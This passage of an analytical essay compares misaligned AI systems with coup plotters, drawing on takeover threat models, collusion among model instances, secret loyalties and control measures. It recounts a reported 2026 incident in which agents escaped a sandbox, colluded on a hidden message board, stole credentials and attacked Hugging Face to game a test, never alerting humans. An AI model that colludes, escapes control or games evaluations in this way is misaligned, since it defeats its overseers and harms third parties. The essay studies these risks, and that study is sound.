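| Routine obedience | People who carry out tasks at a model's direction | Stix and colleagues |
| Credibility | A record of good results, or a role advising a government | Stix and colleagues |
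| Reach | Control over the models that customers use | Ngo |
| Knowledge of others' leanings | Access to the company's internal information | Stix and colleagues, loosely |
| Power to block messages | The ability to alter monitoring tools | Stix and colleagues |
| Power over appointments | Influence over the training of the next model | Ngo; Stix and colleagues |

The AI system might have an advantage over the general in its power over appointments. A general who wants loyal subordinates has to choose from the officers he has, and he may misjudge them. A system that influenced its successor's training could help determine the successor's goals. Routine obedience and credibility are the least certain advantages, because they depend on how people respond to the system rather than on its technical abilities.

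### Many posts, one set of goals

A chief of staff has most of the six advantages in a single post. An AI system that manages user accounts might have one or two, and a system that drafts the minister's briefings might have one or two others. The comparison with a senior plotter is much stronger if the two systems work together.

TakeOverBench, a website that pairs AI takeover stories with the dangerous capabilities each would require, includes a story called *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*. In it, AIs in different roles collude until humans lose control. The site presents this as one of many possible routes and says that nobody can predict the details, though it claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. Karnofsky's 2022 post is among its sources, but TakeOverBench emphasizes the roles the AIs hold.

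Human plotters also try to combine posts, as the Soviet plotters of 1991 did, but they have to recruit one another and maintain trust. Instances of one model might not need to recruit each other. A commenter on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI* observes that a company's accountant and its electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their employer because they want different things, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain and were only pretending to be separate people.

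Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, makes the most important use of this premise. He doesn't think one misbehaving AI would be much of a problem in a world full of AIs, because the others would oppose it or alert people. He sees a danger if developers produce all the most capable systems in a similar way and they all have the same fault, because the systems meant to catch the misbehaviour would then take part in it.

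Instances might also come to share goals after they start work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (online by May 2026) considers an instance that picks up an ambitious long-term goal for any reason. It might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, then pass the goal to other instances by tampering with what they read or with the servers they run on. Redwood Research says that current models are beginning to show signs of being able to set up such copies, and expects this kind of spread to be plausible soon. This would be a form of recruitment, but the recruiter would change the other instances' goals, so it wouldn't have to sound anyone out and risk being reported.

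### Dependence

An army can dismiss a general because other generals can take over. In an interview for AXRP (2021), Christiano describes a future in which AI systems could not be replaced this way. They would be something like the world's employees, and together far more powerful than the humans they work for. People who wanted to reverse this would have no one else to do the work, and the AI systems would be able to stop them. If AI systems count as people, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the change.

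His 2023 talk describes how the world might get there. AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, handle lawsuits and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because events move too fast for humans. As people lose track of how decisions are made, they judge the systems by results. Christiano says that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could at some point take over if they acted together, and things go well because they don't want to. An institution in that position relies on the systems' goals rather than on its ability to replace them.

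Much less dramatic kinds of dependence could protect a misaligned system too. Another commenter on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI* imagines a company with a hundred software developers, one of whom keeps releasing insecure code. The company can sack him and lose 1% of its developers. If the developers are a hundred instances of one model, any remedy has to affect all of them. A manager who would sack a suspicious engineer that afternoon might put up with a suspicious model for months. (The commenter actually draws a hopeful conclusion from this, that companies will have good reason to divide the work among specialised agents with different permissions.)

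### Who compares this with a coup

In the 2023 talk, Christiano says that the situation of AI systems deciding whether to take over is "not totally unlike the dynamics of a normal human revolt or coup". Each system would lose by acting alone, since the others would crush it, but would gain by acting if all the others did. There are two stable outcomes. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to behave, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel.

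Suppose a hundred AI systems would all like to take over, and at least sixty must act together to succeed. If each expects only five others to try, all hundred keep working normally. Then a war distracts the human overseers, and five systems become enough. The systems' goals and their expectations of one another haven't changed, but now all hundred have a reason to act. The overseers couldn't have learned what the systems wanted by watching them work, because loyal systems would have behaved the same way until that day.

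Christiano gives war as an example of a shock that could trigger a takeover, but he thinks a takeover might also build gradually. A few systems could start behaving strangely, others could take this as a sign that humans are losing control, and more could join in. This would be easier to set off if a takeover needed fewer systems. He calls his conclusions speculative and gives them a likelihood in the tens of percent. He also expects clear experimental evidence to appear beforehand if the problem is real.

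This is Singh's coordination game with AI systems as the officers and humanity as the government. It offers a comparison with a coup, but not with a *senior* plotter, because no system outranks another and no human bystander has to choose a side. Christiano's systems can win because together they already run most things. A system trying to take over one ministry, where people still do much of the work, would have to influence those people as a general does, and Christiano doesn't explain in his talk how it would.

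Stix and colleagues also write of an AI-enabled coup, and they list the AI system itself among the actors that might carry one out, along with people who have privileged or unauthorised access to it. But a human leads the coup they describe at length, which is part of their second threat scenario. In that scenario, a company's AI rapidly improves itself through better software alone, without a surge of new hardware that outsiders might notice. A company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the new system, and they use it to manipulate people and build up power until they can challenge the government. Davidson and colleagues reserve "coup" for plots led by people.

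Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. He argues that it often doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs lead it, and that the defences are much the same either way. In the same talk, he makes the most direct case that an AI's position matters. He says a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas poses a very different threat from one that is on an AI company's servers and serving a million people, or one deployed throughout a major military.

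Ngo doesn't call any of this a coup, although he knows the theory well. He also wrote *Power Lies Trembling*, which extends Singh's ideas to political opinion and social norms but not to AI takeover. One of its conclusions is that "rank and firepower are no substitute for information control". If that is right, a system that handles an institution's messages might be better placed than one with a more senior role but no influence over what people hear. METR and TakeOverBench describe dangerous positions without comparing them to a plotter's, while *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI* compares the AI worker to a disloyal employee.

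Stix and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system would have an advantage over human coup leaders because it could gather power through thousands of small improvements, each of which looked natural and useful to the people around it. A general eventually has to act openly, and his colleagues then decide whether to follow him. If the system's rise looked like good work throughout, its colleagues would never face that decision. Such a rise would also fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which requires an overt attempt.

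## The cases against the comparison

Managers who reward an AI system with a bigger job could instead refuse it the job, or have someone check everything important it does there. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their theory of AI on choices like these in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. People who fear losing control of AI expect systems to gain power as they become more capable, until they are too powerful for anyone to stop.

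The comparison with coup plotters is a claim about one way capability becomes power, which is through a senior post. Its critics reject the claim for conflicting reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can keep even a very capable system from gaining much power. Davidson and colleagues expect the power to go to the people who command the systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a capable enough system would gain power wherever it started. Jan Kulveit and colleagues think institutions will give power away without anybody plotting to take it.

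### A clerk with keys

Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a tool that people can and should control. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but deny that an institution must therefore let its systems act unsupervised. Their view fits the image of a clerk who looks after a building's keys and has access to every room but no command authority over the people inside, though they don't use this image.

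Much of the essay is about methods of supervision. Suppose, for example, that a defence ministry uses an AI system to draft orders. Under the security principle of *least privilege*, which gives each user only the access a task requires, the system could write an order but not send it. A simpler and more reliable AI system could read the drafts and pass doubtful ones to an officer. If the ministry did let the drafting system send routine orders, a circuit breaker could halt it after it sent an unusual number in an hour. Auditors would test the system before it started work and at intervals afterwards. Stauffenberg's plot relied on an office that had the Valkyrie plan and could send the orders. If the army had split these responsibilities between offices, he would have needed another accomplice.

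(Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a human to approve every action. They expect that to turn the human into a rubber stamp, or to remove so much of the benefit of automation that a less safe competitor wins.)

They also expect institutions to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. Their evidence that institutions are this careful comes largely from areas like medicine, insurance and criminal justice. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complicated tool for detecting sepsis shows why hospitals might be wary. It did well in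 its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, because it had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first aligning its goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), the Authors Alliance's notice for a podcast with Kapoor, still likens AI to electricity or the internet rather than a runaway superintelligence.

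Testing AI systems in minor jobs first is a flawed safeguard because coup leaders pass the same test. A chief of staff has usually spent decades proving himself reliable in less important posts, and some chiefs of staff then overthrow the government. The test screens out officers who are incompetent or rash, but not one who is patient or who changes his mind after his last promotion.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the AI equivalent, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to act on different ones. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and think defenders have advantages. One advantage, which has no parallel in an army, is that developers can examine a model's internals. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the value of this depends on the system's design and on how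 much developers invest in learning to read those internals.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Such a risk isn't necessarily small, since research could also show that the danger is real.

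The essay also leaves out military AI, which is a more serious gap for a comparison with coups. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That limit is fair, but most of the evidence about coups concerns soldiers. AI laboratories also differ from the cautious institutions the essay uses as examples. A hospital answers to regulators and to patients who can sue, whereas Stix and colleagues worry that a laboratory may apply weaker safeguards when only its own staff use a model.

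The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants worked through an imagined loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute concluded that existing monitoring and response lag well behind what current and near-future models can do. Exercises like these depend heavily on the scenario the organisers write, so they are weak evidence on their own.

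A real case followed in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its infrastructure. OpenAI later announced that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and attacked Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts how the agents secretly communicated through message boards, where one wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that a complicated, tightly connected system is bound to have eventually.

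The incident only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though calling it a normal accident fits that view. OpenAI should be among the companies best able to confine its own models, and it failed, so control looks harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. But the agents gained access to Hugging Face's computers without gaining authority over anyone there. Hugging Face then found and contained the intruder using defences outside the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

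Other critics object to the word "normal". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that people can't treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. That doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who mean their argument to hold even if capabilities advance quickly. *AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to them, argues more convincingly that impacts may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Likewise, an institution that has safely granted a system ten small permissions may not have learned much about whether an eleventh would be safe.

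Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They may be right, but a plotter seldom needs that sort of persuasion. The officer in the earlier worked example acts in his own interest whether he resists or stands aside, so a plotter only has to change what the officer expects to happen.

### The senior plotters are human

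Davidson and colleagues think AI could make coups much easier, but in their scenarios humans give the orders. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who already have most of the advantages of rank. AI systems serve as their staff or troops. If this is right, AI systems should be compared with the plotters' subordinates, not with the senior plotters themselves.

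The first of the three risk factors they identify is *singular loyalty*, which means that the AI systems in an institution obey one person. If such systems replaced soldiers and civil servants, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order. Heads of state have a respectable reason to ask for these systems because they often formally command the armed forces. In a crisis, officials might deploy the systems without adequate safeguards.

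Like a human spy, a system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company could tell his AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into the generation after that. These systems might eventually reach the army without any other human knowing about the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that this would still be very difficult, because the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become easier once AI systems do most AI development and few humans are watching.

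*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has, such as superhuman hacking or political strategy. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to be able to carry out about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and they cite estimates of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ for the human brain. If AI systems used each operation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them around the clock. A chief executive who shut out his colleagues could have sole use of them all.

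One of their fictional scenarios combines all three. Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project, replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He follows the advice of an AI that only he can use and has these systems hide a loyalty to him in every later system, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. When the President escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

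Reeves doesn't have to win a coordination game. Davidson and colleagues say that soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obey one man don't wait to see what other robots will do, so Reeves doesn't need to make his victory look settled. His position helps him earlier, when he decides what the robots will be loyal to. We would learn little about a coup like this one from Singh's evidence about hesitant officers, whether a human or an AI system led it.

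Another scenario still involves human soldiers and is much closer to Singh's theory. Most of an army's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice because it is better than its rivals. A few senior officials hack into it and make it tell all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer knows that his colleagues use the same system and can guess that they have just received the same message, so the message is close to common knowledge. The system would work like a captured radio station that its listeners already trusted.

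This scenario also suggests the best reply to Davidson and colleagues. A misaligned adviser could send the same messages without anyone hacking it. The officers would still need a human side to join, but ambitious officials who believed they were using the system could provide one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if developers have unknowingly failed to align their systems, a human-led coup might succeed only "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". Naguib lost power to Nasser in much this way. Davidson and colleagues add that people are less likely to use a system that is obviously misaligned.

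Having a human leader at the start doesn't settle who will rule at the end, but it does affect which precautions make sense. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden objectives and buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and both should help against human plotters and misaligned systems alike. They also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, which is useless if the system is itself the plotter. Their advice to share strategic capabilities widely would stop one executive from monopolising them, but if the shared model were misaligned, the policy would put it in many more offices.

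### A capable enough system needs no post

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would defeat humanity by means that people can't predict. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. If they are right, it makes little difference whether the system started out advising a minister or answering customer complaints.

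On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, of the same institute, described what the advantage might be. Asked whether superintelligence would give someone the power to control the world, he said that a lot depends on the details. But he thought a system as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine, and that this would probably be decisive. Bourgon was talking about people who possess a superintelligence, but the same technologies would help a system acting for itself, and they could make permissions and colleagues' trust unnecessary.

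Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few important tasks reward speed the way chess does. A chess program wins by quickly searching huge numbers of positions, and a human who teams up with it can hardly do better than follow its advice. In forecasting elections, by contrast, they believe that chance limits accuracy and that trained people with simple tools are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to expect human forecasters to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that he has misunderstood them, because they are comparing AI with people who have tools, including AI, and tools have already taken human abilities far beyond what evolution provided.

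That answer assumes that the AI tools stay loyal to the people using them. A forecaster who works with a misaligned AI system may do worse than he would alone. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the physical and social world. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and nobody can run those at the speed of a computer. A superintelligence that wanted a new weapon would presumably also have to get materials and have the weapon built without anybody stopping it. Starting inside a laboratory or a defence ministry would make this quicker, even if the superintelligence could manage it from elsewhere.

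The July 2026 attack illustrates both sides on a small scale. OpenAI's agents had no post at Hugging Face and got in anyway, as Yudkowsky and Soares might expect. But they started on the computers of a leading AI company, which had given them tools and a task.

The comparison with senior plotters therefore applies to a middle range of capability, where a system can make good use of a post but still needs one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI may pass through this range quickly, and lessons from coups will soon be out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that systems could stay below the top of the range for decades, perhaps permanently.

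### Nobody has to stage a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever sought power. Economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A company that keeps humans in charge may also lose business to one that doesn't, so managers could see the problem and still feel unable to stop.

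This account has no plotter. Every transfer of influence might be legal and look sensible to the person who approved it. There would be no radio announcement and no moment when officers had to choose a side, so advantages in a coordination game would be irrelevant. The systems might even be perfectly aligned with the companies and officials using them.

Davidson and colleagues describe a similar process in government. Rulers of countries that live off oil are often less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. A government that could raise most of its revenue from AI companies might also become less accountable. AI could also replace the officials who now obstruct unlawful orders. But Davidson and colleagues say these changes would make a coup easier, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the damage could be complete without one.

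Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried that institutions will give AI too much control. They say companies will always be tempted to remove human bottlenecks and let AI systems do whole jobs, but they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. This is a good answer to the fear that companies will deploy unreliable systems, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies equally to reliable ones, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still leave everyone else with nothing to bargain with.

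Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an overt AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which smaller AI-induced threats gradually weaken a society. Their own examples of slow harm include growing inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and blame them on people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests.

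The better reply is that a gradual transfer of power to AI and a seizure of power can be two stages of one process. Each job an institution hands over puts an AI system in another position, so Stix and colleagues' story of a system that rises by pleasing its managers could happen in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The two dangers would still need different remedies. If auditors could prove that every AI system in a country faithfully served its principal, the comparison with a disloyal general would no longer give anyone reason to worry. But Kulveit and colleagues would be almost as worried as before, because citizens would still be losing the leverage that comes from being needed. Keeping humans in important jobs would help with both problems, but competition discourages that remedy more than any other.

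### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

- *Can AI systems act together?* The comparison is much stronger if systems in different posts can combine their advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include using some AI systems to oversee others, which fails if the overseers join in. Davidson and colleagues' plotters can simply order their systems to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares could do without cooperation between systems if one were capable enough, and Kulveit and colleagues don't need the systems to agree on anything.

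- *Will people do what an AI system tells them?* If staff check unusual instructions with a human superior, the system remains a clerk with keys. If they act on its messages as they would on a commander's, it has something close to routine obedience. Davidson and colleagues' scenario of the army's shared adviser relies on officers believing what it tells them. The question matters less where machines do the work, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to find a way around anyone who refused.

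- *Can an institution take the post away in time?* Narayanan and Kapoor point to the self-driving car company Cruise, which fell behind its rival Waymo after it lost its licence. Davidson and colleagues propose remote off-switches for autonomous weapons that don't depend on the AI's own judgement, but they worry that a powerful leader could remove such safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would want to withdraw systems that keep them competitive. For Yudkowsky and Soares, anyone who noticed a hostile superintelligence would probably notice too late.

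- *Which kinds of access matter most?* Least privilege protects an institution only if someone knows which privileges are dangerous. Davidson and colleagues' scenarios suggest looking at control over the training of later models, over military systems and over the advice that officers receive. Kulveit and colleagues would look at how much of an institution's work AI does in total, since a thousand harmless permissions could still leave its human members with no say.

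## Whether AI instances can act together without recruiting

A plotter who needs ten colleagues has to approach each of them, and any of them may report him. Suppose each has a 5% chance of informing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so the plot has about a 40% chance of being exposed before it begins. If each also has an even chance of joining, all ten join about once in a thousand attempts. A general who can call his colleagues to an ordinary meeting avoids some of the risk that a captain takes by sounding people out one at a time.

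Now suppose the ten are instances of one AI model, and are perfect copies that would all do the same thing. Approaching all ten is then like approaching one, so the chance that any of them informs is 5% and the chance that all ten join is 50%. The copies are no more willing to join than the colleagues were, since five out of ten join on average in both cases, but the colleagues almost always split.

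### Copies that differ

Real instances share their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, but each has its own task and has read different things. If the copies agree about nearly everything, but each has a 0.1% chance of informing for reasons specific to its own situation, the chance that at least one informs is about 1% with ten copies and 63% with a thousand. A conspiracy of a thousand therefore needs its members to match much more closely than a conspiracy of ten does. If Capozza is right that numbers alone add nothing, the extra 990 copies only increase the risk of exposure.

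A refusal is also more final among copies. A human plotter turned down by one colleague can try another with different grievances, but if a copy refuses because of something in its training, the others will probably refuse too. In the example above, the plot has no members half the time.

Because instances of a model are copies, a developer can test how they respond to a staged opportunity to join a coup hundreds of times before giving any instance a real job. Nobody can test copies of a defence minister this way. If the copies were perfect and the staging convincing, a single test would show what all of them would do. But a deceptively aligned system would behave well whenever it recognised a test, and its copies would recognise the test too.

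A model's behaviour can also depend heavily on its surroundings. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often its models break into computers outside their task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get, instead of the sparser set-up it uses to evaluate research models. That is encouraging about the products, but a developer who had tested only the customers' version would have badly underestimated what the same model might do elsewhere in the company.

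Even perfect copies would need to know when to act. An instance can share the others' goal without knowing what they have seen or whether enough of them are in position. Christiano's systems could start together because they would all notice the same war. Without a public event, an instance could predict what a copy will do by considering what it would do in the same situation, but only if it knows what situation the copy is in. Otherwise the instances have to exchange messages, which an overseer might read. TakeOverBench bases its story of colluding AIs partly on Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) and partly on a 2024 paper by Motwani and colleagues about steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks harmless.

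### The message board of July 2026

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what instances do when they find each other. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

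Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through one particular weakness. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used to break in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

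Agents with hopeless tasks found signs of one another while looking for ways to cheat. The first message on the main board, posted on 8 July, was a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. No agent had first checked whether others were willing to join. An agent that found the board could read what the others were trying to do and start work. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because instances of similar models with similar tasks already shared the missing context. Agents also had the same ideas separately. A different board had opened about five hours before the main one, and two agents appear to have each invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart.

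So far this looks like the copies in the arithmetic, but the agents probably didn't cooperate only because they shared a model. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. Training sometimes rewarded this, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing rose sharply over one training run. The agents had therefore already learned to work with agents they didn't know, and a model without that history might have left the board alone.

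Some agents still recruited others. Several experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and in many of them it told a long-running agent to find volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets. One recruit agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The recruit seems to have given in.

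Perfect copies in identical situations would not have needed this kind of persuasion. The agents' situations differed, and an agent with plenty of budget left had more to lose than one that was nearly finished. But unlike the Japanese officers of the Cherry Blossom Society, the recruiters could ask openly, because no one who read the request was going to report it.

The agents also had trouble telling each other apart. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Rules for joint decisions worked unevenly. One agent waited properly for objections before replacing a missing file, while another announced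 a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Officers know their general's face and voice, but an instance trying to give orders to a thousand others needs another way to identify itself, which any other instance may be able to copy.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they came to believe that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it. That was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly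 wanted to find solutions or other agents' work.

OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test, and neither describes a bid for power. Some agents also had aims beyond the test. In the same analysis, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help the other agents or the group. A general who collected passwords because they might be useful to his friends would worry his government, even if he had no plans to overthrow it. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

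Hundreds of agents worked on the wrong problem for days because they shared a false belief that a grader would read their records. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have handed in the answers they had. Instances that understand each other without explanation can also misread the same paper in the same way, and each then finds that the others agree with its misreading.

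### Those that stayed out

About 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack. Many of them probably had no chance to, because the attack became widespread only on 11 July. Of the 533 agents then active on the board, more than 90% took part. The share had been about 20% until an agent confirmed that one way of getting in worked, then rose within hours. This resembles officers moving to the winning side in a coup, except that nobody would have punished an agent for sticking to its own task. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their instructions but joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

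Wijk and colleagues give one example of an agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to his data, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. So objections could have some effect, but they were rare, and the agents addressed them to each other.

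None of the agents told a human, and a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about six in a million. Either agents almost never tell a human in such conditions or their choices were closely linked, and both possibilities would help a plotter.

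However, the conditions may have mattered a great deal. One agent noted that it had no user to notify. Others decided that reporting was not part of their task, and some reported problems to the message board as if it were the proper authority. A company could give every agent a simple way to reach a person and train agents to use it, so the silence of July 2026 may reflect how OpenAI had set up these agents more than how AI agents behave in general. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability.

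The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Since instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. There is little doubt about the main events, because thousands of messages survive, but the counts of motives and of agents that thought of reporting are less certain.

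### How few can move the rest

Laboratory experiments show more clearly how instances come to act alike, though much less is at stake. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 instances of one model played a naming game. In each round, a program paired two instances at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An instance could see its own last five rounds, but nobody had told it that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, and so did groups of 200.

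Groups often settled on a letter that the instances had not favoured individually. When the only choices were Q and M, an instance with no history picked each about equally often, but groups tended to end up with M because instances reacted unevenly to their past rounds. After two failed rounds, an instance of Llama 3.1 with one particular history chose M 85% of the time, while one with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested a single copy with nothing in its memory would have called the model unbiased. Testing a copy beforehand is therefore less informative if the danger lies in how copies affect one another.

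Flint Ashery and colleagues then let a group settle on one letter and added a committed minority of instances that always gave the other. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The share needed was 2% in one group of 48, which is a single instance, and 67% in one group of 24, which is a majority. It depended on the model and on whether the minority was pushing the letter that groups of that model preferred anyway. In comparable experiments with people, about 25% was enough.

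Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found the same lopsidedness when they worked out the thresholds for large groups. Among instances of a DeepSeek model, 3% could move the rest from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. They also found that a minority can sometimes do better by moving the group to a third word first. For some pairs of words, this made possible a change that no minority could have achieved directly. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word reduced the total effort. Still, a group that resists a direct change may not resist the same change in two steps.

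A committed instance's position might matter, not just how many allies it has. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) gives each instance a fixed set of contacts and places the committed ones among the best connected, among the worst connected or at random. Of the variables in these experiments, this placement is about the closest to rank.

The letter games support only limited conclusions. The instances had no reason besides the points to prefer one letter to another, whereas a model trained to refuse harmful requests has a reason to resist some changes. Committed instances never wavered because the researchers had fixed their answers in advance. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also cites recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations, and uses simpler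 artificial agents instead. The experiments do show that instances readily follow one another when they have no reason to differ, and the rush to join the Hugging Face attack suggests that this can also happen when the action is plainly wrong.

### Would a tenth be enough?

In Davidson's interview with AXRP, the host suggested that a coup would be harder to carry out with AI systems that were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that a plotter might need only 10% of them to be secretly loyal to him, if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The loyal 10% would create a fait accompli, and nobody would block it. Davidson was talking about systems that serve a human plotter, but the same reasoning would apply if the 10% were misaligned and acting for themselves.

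Davidson's tenth has an easier task than the committed minorities in the naming game because it doesn't have to convert the rest, who only need to stay passive. Unlike a human officer, an AI system has no career to lose by backing the wrong side, so its passivity would most likely come from its developer. A cautious company might reasonably teach its systems to do nothing when in doubt, but in a coup that rule would favour whoever moved first. Teaching them to fight off coups is also risky, because a system would have to decide for itself who is staging one, and a plotter could try to persuade it that the government is.

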